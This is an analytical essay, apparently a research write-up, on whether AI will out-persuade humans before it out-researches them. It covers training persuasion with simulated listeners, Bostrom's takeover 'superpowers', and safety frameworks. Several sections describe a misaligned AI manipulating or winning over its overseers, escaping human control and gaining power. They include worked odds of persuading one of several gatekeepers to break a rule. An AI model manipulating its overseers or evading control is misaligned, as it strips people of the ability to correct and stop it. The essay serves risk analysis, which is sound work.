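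Much of the case that persuasion is easy to train depends on finding cheap substitutes for paid participants. One substitute is a language model that plays the listener. It takes up no one's time, and the developer can reset it to the same opinion before each attempt, so the attempts can be compared.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a small model to persuade a listener played by Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model also became more persuasive to listeners played by models from two other companies, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. It remained less persuasive than the leading models, which had not had this training.

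*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) goes further by scoring each message as well as the final outcome. After every turn, the method inspects the probabilities inside the simulated listener to estimate what it now believes. In its simplest form, the score for a turn is

*reward = belief after the turn − belief before it*

The rewards for each message add up to the total change in the listener's belief over the conversation, so the algorithm can identify which messages changed it. Tracking a human listener's belief this way would mean asking her to rate her agreement after every message, which would disrupt the conversation. Training with per-message rewards also made the model better at persuading simulated listeners it had not encountered before.

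But success with simulated listeners may not carry over to people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI model. Human persuaders could win over a strictly rational program, but o3 could not. When the listeners were people acting on their own preferences, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and the human persuaders 45%. A developer who had tested only against the program would have wrongly ranked the humans above o3. A language model is a more realistic listener than a rule-based program, but it may differ from people in ways nobody has noticed.

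Checking whether a simulated listener is realistic also takes human data. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated listeners with a sample of 84 people. If people varied as much as they did in the 2026 experiments, the average shift in a sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 points, nearly as large as AI's lead over the elite debaters. A simulator could pass such a check and still be too inaccurate to guide training for improvements of a point or two.

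#### Clicks, reactions and chat logs

Companies with many users don't have to recruit anyone. In advertising, they can measure what people do rather than what they say they believe. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training a model on live clicks, with the goal of increasing

*click rate of the model's text − click rate of the human-written text*

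Each view of an ad provides very little information because most people don't click. If 1% of viewers click, detecting a rise to 1.1% takes about 155,000 views per version, which a large platform can collect from its normal traffic. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta staff trained a reward model for advertisements, used it to train a text-writing model, and tested the result on the live platform. Companies can therefore already train ad-writing models on human behaviour, though a click is a much smaller effect than a lasting change of mind.

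Chat companies can use their users' reactions in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, the predicted rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. According to the paper, training on this score alone would favour a positive tone too heavily.

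People often like to hear what they already think, so positive reactions are not evidence of persuasion. Barnes expected that training on simple customer feedback would produce systems that reinforce users' beliefs. That would make a model agreeable without making it good at persuading people who disagree. But when raters cannot check an answer, they are most likely to approve of the one that convinces them, whether or not it is right. Training on human approval therefore gives a model some practice at being convincing. This may have contributed to the jump in GPT-4o's persuasiveness, though nobody outside OpenAI can test that explanation.

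Ordinary chat logs come closer to measuring persuasion itself. Some users state an opinion, ask about the other side and then say the chatbot has convinced them. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users did this, they would produce 80,000 such conversations a week, more than Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. But counting these conversations would not be enough, because users who ask for opposing arguments may already be wavering. To learn what changed their minds, a company would have to randomly assign users different versions of the model and compare the results. It would have enough data to do this, but it would have to be willing to experiment on users' opinions.

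### Practice, evolution and investment

One argument that AI will surpass humans at research first is that language models practise programming millions of times but get almost no practice at influencing people. They learn about people by reading, which may teach them to predict what someone will do but not how to change it. By this reasoning, even very capable AI systems would remain poor persuaders unless developers paid for a great deal of human interaction or found a good substitute.

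The 2026 results refute this argument for the conversational bar. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted the companies' ordinary models, without additional training for persuasion, and the models beat experts with years of practice. The argument is still plausible for the broad bar, since training text contains few complete records of how someone won another person's trust over several years.

Barnes adds that evolution should have left few easy ways to change someone's mind, because people in the environments where humans evolved probably gained by manipulating others and lost out when others manipulated them. She also points to the small measured effects of political canvassing and to failed attempts at extreme manipulation, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme. Evolution may have made people such good persuaders that AI will struggle to beat them, or so resistant to persuasion that even an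 excellent persuader achieves little. Neither obstacle applies to programming, which our ancestors didn't need for survival.

People were not hard to beat, at least in a text conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual human persuaders' impact, counting 43 debaters twice, before and after coaching. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9. The statistical method pulls extreme individual results towards the average, so the best persuader may have been somewhat better than that. But without this adjustment, only three estimates were significantly above the AI's, when about 16 would be expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI.

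However, humans evolved to persuade people they knew, face to face, with their voices, expressions and reputations. A text exchange with a stranger leaves out most of that. When the AI had to write at the same length and speed as coached debaters, it only tied with them. The evolutionary argument may therefore still apply to speech and to long relationships, which matter more for the broad bar than for the conversational one.

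The third argument is that AI companies are deliberately training models to do research. OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher, and a company benefits whenever its models get better at speeding up its own work. No comparable programme for political persuasion is known. Data on persuasion is also scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow most transcripts from the 2026 experiments to be shared, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects could help someone train a persuasive model.

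Persuasion has wealthy customers. Barnes estimated that spending on digital advertising was about $400 billion in 2020 and spending on propaganda was in the tens of billions, and a small share of either would pay for a major research project. But she doubted that this money would produce competent work, since few organisations can develop powerful AI. She compared this to medicine, where the protein-structure program AlphaFold was developed by DeepMind, an AI company, despite the great size of the pharmaceutical industry.

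Developers invest more in research skills, which is a good reason to expect faster progress in research from now on. So far, though, AI has passed the conversational bar with little known effort aimed at it, while developers worked hard to reach the task bar. This suggests that, given general training, the conversational bar was the easier one to reach. It doesn't show that persuasion costs less to train from scratch, because both skills depend on general training, which is enormously expensive.

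### Limits set by the listener

Persuasion may have a ceiling that research doesn't have, because listeners can refuse to be moved when an argument seems too persuasive, while a computer will run a program however good it is.

Some evidence for a ceiling on persuasion comes from single written messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefits of larger models diminished sharply. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote more coherently and consistently, and a message that is already coherent has little left to gain from this. In the conversations tested in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, however, each tenfold increase in computation came with about the same gain in persuasion across the range of models. A ceiling on single messages therefore need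 not apply to conversations, where the AI can answer objections. Even so, a fixed gain for each tenfold increase means that each additional point of persuasion takes more computation than the last.

Part of the apparent ceiling comes from the way researchers measure agreement. Someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up only 10 points. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over the human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile, and 3.7 points at the 75th. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. More than half of the opponents remained unconvinced even after talking with the AI, so a better persuader could win over more of them, though some may be impossible to persuade.

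People may also become more resistant to AI persuasion as they learn about it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The conversation still corrected their beliefs, but by 28% less. The same reduction would lower the AI's impact in the 2026 experiments from 12.9 points to about 9.3, still above the canvassers' 6.9. The warning also made people less willing to use AI at all.

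Growing suspicion also makes persuasion harder to train. A reward model learns from how people responded in the past, so if they grow wary of a technique, its predictions become outdated and the developer has to collect new conversations. Research training does not require this repeated collection, because a program that passed a test last year will still pass it this year.

A ceiling on persuasion would keep AI from passing the broad bar only if it were so low that even a perfect persuader could do only slightly better than a great politician. The history of great persuaders is some evidence that the ceiling is higher. Barnes treats what the most charismatic people could do, given plenty of time and information about their target, as a minimum for what is possible. An AI that could do as well with each of millions of people at once would have far more total influence than any of them, even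 if it were no more persuasive with any one person.

### When the score comes late

Barnes expects persuasion to come early mainly because it can be a short task. Winning someone over can take minutes or hours, whereas strategic planning takes months or years and is much harder to train by reinforcement learning. A model can also imitate skilled human persuaders, and a listener's tone gives an early sign of success.

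She was right that AI would not need to plan over months to out-persuade humans in conversation. But persuasion's shorter tasks give it less of an advantage than they did in 2021, because models' time horizons on software tasks now run to many hours. That is long enough for much of research engineering as well as a 14-minute conversation.

Training a model for lasting influence is a different problem. Barnes acknowledges that a person's answer immediately after a conversation is a weak training signal, because it is short-term and people do not always believe what they say. She suggests follow-up surveys. The 2026 results allow a rough estimate of how many conversations those would require. If a developer made a model 10% more persuasive, the gain measured immediately would be 1.3 points on the AI's 12.9, and detecting it would take about 3,000 conversations per version. Measured five to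 ten months later, the gain would be 0.19 points on 1.9, and detecting it would take about 140,000 conversations per version.

This assumes opinions vary no more several months after the conversation than right after it, which is optimistic. It also leaves out the people who never answer the follow-up. And the developer has to wait most of a year for each result, by which time the model is probably out of date. A developer could train on immediate opinion change instead, but the technique that changes opinions most during the conversation may not be the one that people still find convincing months later.

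#### Slow experiments and limited computing power

Some research also takes a long time to score. A program can time a piece of code in minutes, but the value of a new way to train large models may not be clear until someone has trained a large model with it. Suppose that scoring an attempt to speed up code takes one chip ten minutes, and testing a new training method takes 1,000 chips a week. A million attempts to speed up code would then use about as much computing time as one test of a training method (167,000 chip-hours versus 168,000). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why training on verifiable rewards can make a model excellent at speeding up code while teaching it little about which large experiments to run.

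Small experiments can stand in for large ones, just as simulated listeners can stand in for people, but in both cases the results may not carry over. Anthropic, for example, found that its agents' methods did not transfer cleanly to larger models. A company could also train a model to predict the results of the company's own past experiments. A program can check those predictions immediately, but only for experiments that someone has already thought of running.

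Limited computing power therefore makes it harder to train AI for the full research bar, and slows the research itself. Human researchers gain no advantage from this, because they have to wait for the same experiments. It may also make good judgement more valuable, since a laboratory that can run ten large experiments a year has more reason to choose them well than one that can run a thousand. Persuasion depends less on computing power. Ten times as much would add only about 1.6 points, and people's time is usually scarcer.

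For the two higher bars, then, the contrast between cheap, exact scores for research and slow, noisy ones for persuasion largely disappears. Research still has an advantage because AI companies are already paying for the large experiments and want models that can choose them. Companies whose chatbots talk with the same people for months have a similar opportunity in persuasion. They could measure how those people's opinions change without recruiting anyone, and across far more than 140,000 conversations. If one of them decided to train for lasting influence, much of the present case for expecting research to come first would no longer hold.

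## How persuasion could become power, and what limits it

Skill at persuasion or research could lead to power, though neither skill is power in itself. An AI can use research to improve itself and persuasion to get help from people who already have money, authority or machines.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered which skills would most help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to the book, summarises his six "cognitive superpowers" and their uses.

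| Superpower | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the AI's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, escaping human control, getting people to act as the AI wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
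| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the other aims |

Bostrom calls a skill a superpower only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could be more persuasive than any politician and still fall short, because all the world's parties, churches, advertisers and broadcasters might together have more influence. Bostrom's standard is much higher than even the broad bar, which compares AI with the best individual persuaders.

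AI research belongs mainly under intelligence amplification, which is unusual among Bostrom's six superpowers because it can produce the other five. An AI that is very good at AI research might give itself social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself, until it does most of the improving. It may then use that ability to develop whichever superpowers it still lacks, including superhuman persuasion, before preparing in secret and finally acting in the open.

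Social manipulation doesn't make an AI more intelligent, but the AI might use it to get from people what it would otherwise have to build through research. In a famous human precedent from 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard, with help from his colleague Eugene Wigner, got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs. The letter helped lead to a project that employed about 130,000 people at its peak and that the physicists could never have carried out alone.

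The atomic bomb worked because the physics was right and enough people could do the engineering. Persuasion can obtain only what people know how to make or can discover, and only as fast as people work. An AI that does its own research doesn't have those limits. But a minister's authority and a general's command exist because other people recognise them, and persuasion is a more direct way to get that kind of power than research.

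The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the guide, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to how much power humans gained from a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection is stronger against intelligence amplification than against social manipulation, since an AI with powerful people on its side already has some power. The remaining doubt about persuasion is whether much greater skill would win an AI much more help.

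AI persuasion could become power in three ways. People or states could use AI to sway the public, the companies that supply AI could control what it argues for, or an AI with its own aims could win over a few well-placed people.

### People and states using AI on the public

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could strengthen already powerful groups, such as large corporations, political campaigns and states, because they can most easily get and use the best systems. AI was more persuasive than both experts and laypeople in their experiments, so these organisations could use it to replace the professionals who run their text campaigns. The number of skilled people they can hire would then no longer limit how many conversations they hold.

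*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the most detailed early account of where this might lead. It describes several kinds of tool besides chatbots. An "analyzer" tests which messages work on which audiences. A "feeder" selects the news and search results a person sees. A "coach" reads a conversation and tells a human persuader what to say next. Campaigns that use AI have had the problem that many people stop listening when they learn they are talking to a machine, and a coach would avoid this.

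Kokotajlo expects ideologies to use persuasion tools to win converts and to make existing members more resistant to rival ideas. The balance between ideologies might not change if all of them had equally good tools, but he thinks access would be uneven, because larger movements have more money and data and the tools improve with use. The likely result would be fewer and more powerful ideologies. They might also split less often, since centrally controlled tools could keep their members' beliefs uniform.

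He argues that even minor improvements could matter, and gives the example of a tool that helps a movement's ideas spread 10% better. If that advantage held each time the ideas passed from one group of people to the next, they would reach about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as many people in the tenth round as they would have otherwise, and almost 11 times as many in the 25th. These figures are upper limits, since a movement runs out of new people to reach and its rivals respond. People also lose interest. Most of AI's effect on opinions fades within months, so people would have to pass an idea on fairly soon to keep it spreading.

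Kokotajlo considers it possible but not probable that better tools for every side would help the truth to win, since he doubts that two decades of the internet have had that effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' data support his doubt. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. If listeners can't tell which claims are accurate, having the facts on your side is not much of an advantage.

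Much existing political advocacy is also selective or misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect on public knowledge depends on whether AI is more or less accurate than the persuasion it replaces. It also depends on whether people can absorb a rapid stream of claims or lose track of which ones matter.

#### Rivals with the same tools

An obvious objection is that opponents can use the same AI. This prevents anyone from having a monopoly on persuasion, but it doesn't necessarily make the contest even. Suppose that two campaigns' effects simply subtract from each other:

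*net shift = effect per person × (share A reaches − share B reaches)*

Giving two campaigns the same persuasive AI can increase the advantage of the one that already reaches more people. If campaign A reaches 40% of voters and campaign B reaches 10%, A's lead in reach is 30 percentage points. With human persuaders who move people 7.3 points, as in the policy experiments, that lead produces a net shift of 2.2 points toward A. If both campaigns switch to an AI that moves people 12.9 points, the net shift rises to 3.9 points.

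If AI lets the smaller campaign, B, reach 40% as well, the net shift is zero. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Whether it does depends on what was holding them back. AI can replace canvassers that a small group could not afford, but it can't by itself supply an audience, and reaching people currently seems to be the main expense. This favours organisations that already have large audiences.

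Rivals also need time to catch up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but the United States sent a person into space less than a month after the Soviet Union did. A one-month lead in persuasion would usually make little difference unless an election or treaty vote fell within it. An election matters because the winner can stay in office for years after his voters have changed their minds back.

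The objection is weakest where the government doesn't let its rivals speak. Kokotajlo suspects that better persuasion tools would put democracies at a major disadvantage against totalitarian states, partly because tactics for dividing a society would probably improve too. A government that controls the media could also use AI to persuade its own citizens without competing against an opponent's AI. But such a government already relies on censorship and fear, so it may gain less from better arguments than a democratic party would.

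Clark describes an awkward choice about who should have persuasive AI. If the market decides, advertising and marketing may become far more effective, with harmful side effects. If only governments are allowed to use it, power becomes more concentrated, which would be especially dangerous under an authoritarian regime trying to stay in power.

#### Whether societies would adapt

People notice when something strange is happening and change their behaviour, unlike software, in which the same flaw works every time until someone repairs it. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* argues that if a trading program began to gather a large part of the world's wealth, the world would close its stock markets or make traders come in person and sign on paper. People who felt that chatbots were winning too many arguments could similarly stop discussing politics with strangers online.

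Kokotajlo himself expects persuasion to improve gradually and defences to improve alongside it, leaving public reasoning somewhat worse but not ruined. He gives about a 5% chance that AI persuasion is a more important problem than the traditional one of making AI systems pursue the right goals. AI has so far had weak effects on real campaigns, which fits this moderate view better than the dramatic one.

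But adaptation can come too late. Kokotajlo mentions suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio assisted the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. Both had many other causes, but if the suggestions are right, societies learned to live with these technologies only after terrible harm. Kokotajlo also points out that modern tools can learn continuously from how people respond, while older propagandists relied on slower and less reliable signals. The defences may therefore have to improve faster than in the past.

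Adapting has costs as well. People who trust no argument from a stranger are harder to deceive, but they are also harder to warn.

### Suppliers deciding what AI will argue for

If everyone can use the same AI, its supplier may gain more power than any of its users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build and control persuasive systems can decide which positions their systems will argue for. Even if two campaigns pay the same price for the same model, it may produce better arguments for one of them.

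In the crudest case, a company's model argues for one side of a question and refuses to argue for the other, which has to use human persuaders instead. Based on the figures from the policy experiments, the favoured side would then have an advantage of 5.6 points (12.9 − 7.3) per conversation. The refusal would affect who wins even if the company had a respectable reason for it, such as a rule against arguing for something it considers harmful.

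A supplier can also influence people without winning an argument. Kokotajlo thinks selective or biased reporting is a much bigger problem than fake news, and a chatbot that answers questions has to choose what to include. It could report only true facts and still lead most of its users towards one conclusion. This is like the accidental scenario Altman described, except that someone may have chosen the conclusion.

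Suppliers may also determine how accurate AI persuasion is. Participants in the experiments could rarely recognise inaccurate claims, so Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the people who train, prompt and oversee the models. A company that takes this responsibility seriously could greatly improve public debate, while a careless or partisan one could do widespread damage.

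Competition limits this power, because users who dislike one company's model can switch to another's. They can also run an open model on their own machines, where the supplier can no longer change what it argues for. But competition works only if users notice the bias and the alternatives don't share it. A company whose model refused to help one party would have trouble hiding this, since anyone could ask the model to argue both sides. It would be much harder to detect a model that argued slightly more effectively for one side. If outsiders had to measure the difference through conversations with people, as in the 2026 experiments, they would need roughly 10,000 conversations to reliably detect a difference of one point.

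The supplier's influence may fall once the public suspects a bias, but in a test by DiGiuseppe and Robison, a warning of bias reduced ChatGPT's effect by only a little over a quarter. A warning might do even less if people have heard it many times and have used the model for years without trouble.

A supplier's power is also limited because its employees can expose it, its customers can leave and governments can regulate it. But a government may tell a supplier what its model should argue for, and the supplier's power then becomes the state's. Competition and public criticism offer much less protection in that case.

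### An AI that wins over a few people

In both previous cases, people decide what the AI should argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, could also use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgements of the people who oversee it. Kokotajlo's essay offers less support for this possibility than for the first case, because people control most of the tools it describes.

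Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that we should worry about a large set of AIs even if they have no bodies, a lack that people sometimes cite to dismiss the danger. It compares them to a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, comparable in number to our own, who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. We would be right to worry about those humans, it argues. The comparison supports concern about AIs that are numerous, skilled and working together more than it supports concern about a single AI whose only special skill is persuasion.

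History might suggest that persuasion alone could be enough to take power. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler each gained control of a great state with human-level persuasion, and other people did the physical work of government. An AI that supported a human leader wouldn't need to be much more persuasive than they were, or to appear in public. By this argument, it also wouldn't need the extreme forms of persuasion that some people imagine, such as near-hypnotic control.

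The argument has weaknesses. These men are famous because they succeeded, and a fair estimate would also count the far larger number of ambitious, persuasive people who failed. They also took power in exceptional times. Lenin achieved little for years until a world war weakened the Russian state. An AI could wait for a crisis too, but waiting would give people more time to discover its goals. These leaders relied on armies, parties and violence as well as persuasion. Their careers show that persuasive people can sometimes gain enormous power, but not that an AI could do it reliably.

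#### One of ten, or all of five

Much depends on how many people would have to agree. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one person to take some step, and that each person decides independently of the others. If it needs only one of *n* people, its chance of success is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If an AI needs to persuade only one of ten people, and has an independent chance *p* of 0.2 with each, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If it needs to persuade all of *m* people, its chance is *pᵐ*, which for five people is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%.

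| People who must agree | Success if *p* is 20% | Success if *p* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 89% | 99.4% |
| At least three of five | 6% | 32% |
| All five | 0.03% | 1% |

In the second column, greater skill seems to make the most difference when a decision needs a majority. When one person is enough, a mediocre persuader who can approach ten people will usually succeed, so an AI wouldn't need to pass the broad bar to be dangerous. When everyone must agree, an AI with twice the chance of persuading each person would still be very unlikely to persuade them all.

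People don't really decide independently. They talk to one another, share an outlook, or were chosen for the same job by the same employer. As an extreme case, suppose the AI's approach suits the whole group half of the time, giving it a 40% chance with each person, and has no chance with anyone the rest of the time. The average chance per person is still 20%. But the chance of winning over at least one of ten people falls from 89% to about 50%, and the chance of winning over all five rises from 0.03% to 0.5%, about 16 times as high. Requiring several people to agree therefore gives less protection when they are all likely to make the same mistake than it would if they decided independently.

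The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the AI. A group is much safer if its members report attempts as well as refusing. Suppose half of the people who refuse also report the attempt, and a report stops the AI from trying again. With each person, the AI then has a 20% chance of success, a 40% chance of being reported and a 40% chance of having to try someone else. If it can approach up to ten people, its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is about 33%, compared with 89% if nobody reports. If everyone who refused reported it, its chance would be 20%.

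All of these probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the 2026 policy experiments, the AI won over almost half of the people who initially opposed a policy, but they risked nothing by changing their rating. Someone asked to break a rule at work could lose her job, and she might also have been warned that an AI would try to persuade her. But the experiments measured the effect of one conversation at a time, while a person who works with an AI every day may have hundreds.

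### Dependence on human labour

An AI that can persuade but can't run an economy still needs people to mine the materials for its chips, operate the factories and repair the power lines. So it might seem that people could always stop it by refusing to cooperate.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a way to think about when this dependence would end. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she described a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to maintain their own power supply and chips, and eventually to mine, build and invent whatever they needed to grow. Self-sufficiency depends on what people have handed over to AI as well as on what AI can do, so AI systems that could run power stations would not be self-sufficient if people still ran all of them.

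In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines take a long time to spread through the physical world. Six years earlier, he had watched small robots deliver lunch at a university and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but they still aren't everywhere. He also points to knowledge that no one has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

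Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by experiment. She thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful. The number of robots would still be a constraint. If manufacturers made 10,000 useful robots a year and doubled their output annually, they would take ten years to reach about 10 million a year. Lee adds that robots that break down every week would not be economical, however many there were. Cotra does not rule out a faster path, in which very advanced AI invents small self-replicating machines and needs few robots.

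#### What the dependence prevents

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She wants researchers to track this number because the difference between a million and a thousand matters a great deal. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough to sustain the systems.

Suppose only one person in 10,000 would knowingly help an AI against the rest of humanity. The AI would have to reach 10 million people to find 1,000 such helpers, which a popular chatbot could easily do. Finding 10 million helpers would require reaching 100 billion people, many times the number alive.

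But an AI that needs 10 million workers does not need 10 million knowing supporters. A miner in Chile works for her wages and may not know or care who ultimately benefits from the copper. Dictators depend on the labour of millions who never agreed to be ruled by them, and most keep working because refusing alone would hurt them badly and achieve nothing. An AI's dependence on workers protects people only if enough of them learn what is happening and can refuse together. A persuasive AI could make both less likely.

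Planned Obsolescence similarly distinguishes extinction from loss of control. An AI that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself, so its dependence on people is a strong protection against extinction. Dependence protects less well against loss of control, because AI systems might take over and keep control while people still did important physical jobs for them. They could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. That could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

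Clark calls progress towards self-sufficiency an implicit measure of how much bargaining power people still have over AI. Persuasion affects whether they use that power. Workers who could shut down every data centre in the world might never do so, because they had become convinced there was no reason to.

### If persuasion comes first

If AI passed the broad persuasion bar while people were still better at research, people would remain necessary for both physical work and the next advances in AI. A persuasive system would have to convince people to build a better version of it, and they could change their minds or find that they didn't know how.

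By the time people have to decide whether AI is safe, who may control it and when to slow down, persuasion by AI might already have compromised their judgement. Kokotajlo argues that worse public reasoning would make society worse at noticing and solving problems in general, including problems with AI. He adds that the important date is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, rather than when an AI takes control. If persuasion weakens people's ability to respond, that date comes sooner, even if the AI's research abilities haven't improved.

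There are also advantages to AI surpassing humans at persuasion before research. A persuasive AI that is only a moderate researcher gives people a chance to see the problem while they can still address it. If someone catches such a system manipulating its users, the scandal could lead to precautions that abstract warnings would not have. AI could also argue for those precautions as effectively as for anything else. Whether persuasion harms people's judgement depends on who directs it and whether opponents can answer.

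The two skills could also reinforce each other. A persuasive system, or the company that owns it, may find it easier to attract money, staff and permission to build data centres. These could speed up research into AI and so shorten the period in which persuasion is ahead.

### If research comes first

If AI passed the full research bar first, people would be less exposed to superhuman persuasion while deciding whether to let AI take over its own development. But they might have less time to decide, and less bargaining power after handing over the research.

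If AI out-researches humans first, better persuasion could follow quickly, because AI researchers could work on it directly. They might design better simulated listeners, find ways to learn more from a few conversations, or discover what makes influence last. Bostrom argues that strong research skill can produce other skills, and this is the best reason to think that humans wouldn't remain the better persuaders for long.

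The need to test on people would still slow the process, because even a superhuman researcher would have to wait months to see whether its influence lasts, or else check its simulated listeners against real people. An AI could therefore become more persuasive in text conversation very soon after passing the full research bar, but it might take longer to prove that it can influence people lastingly.

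An AI that excelled at research might also need persuasion less. It could earn money with inventions instead of asking for donations, and design machines instead of recruiting workers. But factories take time to build, even from perfect designs. By both Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, AI could well surpass the best researchers years before it stopped needing human labour. During those years it would still need people to cooperate, so persuasion would remain useful to it even if it surpassed humans at research first.

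### Why the length of the gap matters

The order in which AI gains these two skills matters more if the gap between them is long. If superhuman persuasion and superhuman research arrive three months apart, the world soon has both, and the order matters mainly for what happens in those months. If they arrived ten years apart, people would live through two or more national elections with only one of them.

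A longer period in which AI can out-persuade humans but not out-research them gives persuaders more time to gain offices, customers and allies, but it also gives everyone else more time to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals need nine months to build a comparable system and the public needs two years to become properly wary. If the period lasts six months, the leader faces neither a rival nor a wary public before research catches up. If it lasts six years, the leader has serious competition after nine months and faces a wary public as well for the last four years. A longer period can therefore be better or worse. It is worst if the persuader makes early gains permanent, for example by changing election rules or taking control of the courts, because later competition can then do little to reverse them.

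In research, a gap of a given length matters more when progress is faster. The time horizons of AI models on software tasks have recently doubled about every four months. If that continued, a one-year gap would contain three doublings, and models at the end of it could complete tasks eight times as long as those at the start. That could be the difference between an AI that helps researchers and one that replaces many of them, and a year is a short time for a legislature to respond. If each doubling took two years instead, the same eightfold change would take six years, and institutions would have far more time to react.

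Which ability comes first matters most, then, when the gap between them is long compared with the time people need to respond, or when an irreversible decision falls within it. A vote that gives one company or one leader lasting control over AI could be such a decision. If the vote comes during the gap, it matters a great deal whether voters have just been exposed to an AI that is superhuman at persuasion or to one that is superhuman only at research.

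## How safety policies treat persuasion and research automation

AI companies have prepared in more detail for AI that automates research than for AI that persuades. They publish their plans in safety frameworks, which list the abilities a company considers dangerous, thresholds for those abilities, and the precautions the company will take when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

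### Thresholds for persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the first version, from 2023, it committed to testing its models in several risk categories, including persuasion, and to rating the risk before and after safeguards. The second version has three tracked categories, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

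Under its new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion arguably fails the last criterion, because its effects build up over many conversations and most of the opinion change in the 2026 experiments faded within months. It is harder to argue that persuasion isn't measurable, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's lead over each group of experts to within about 1.5 points.

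OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that many of the risks, such as influence operations, are best addressed through the whole system, for example by monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. Evidence from real campaigns lends this some support. Besides good arguments, an influence operation needs accounts and an audience, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

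But monitoring begins only after the model is in use, and OpenAI can monitor only what passes through its own systems. If a campaign worker copies the model's advice into a private chat, OpenAI doesn't see that chat. Monitoring for abuse by customers would also miss a slight bias in the model itself. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 version more broadly for saying hardly anything about the tests themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but the changes it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion.

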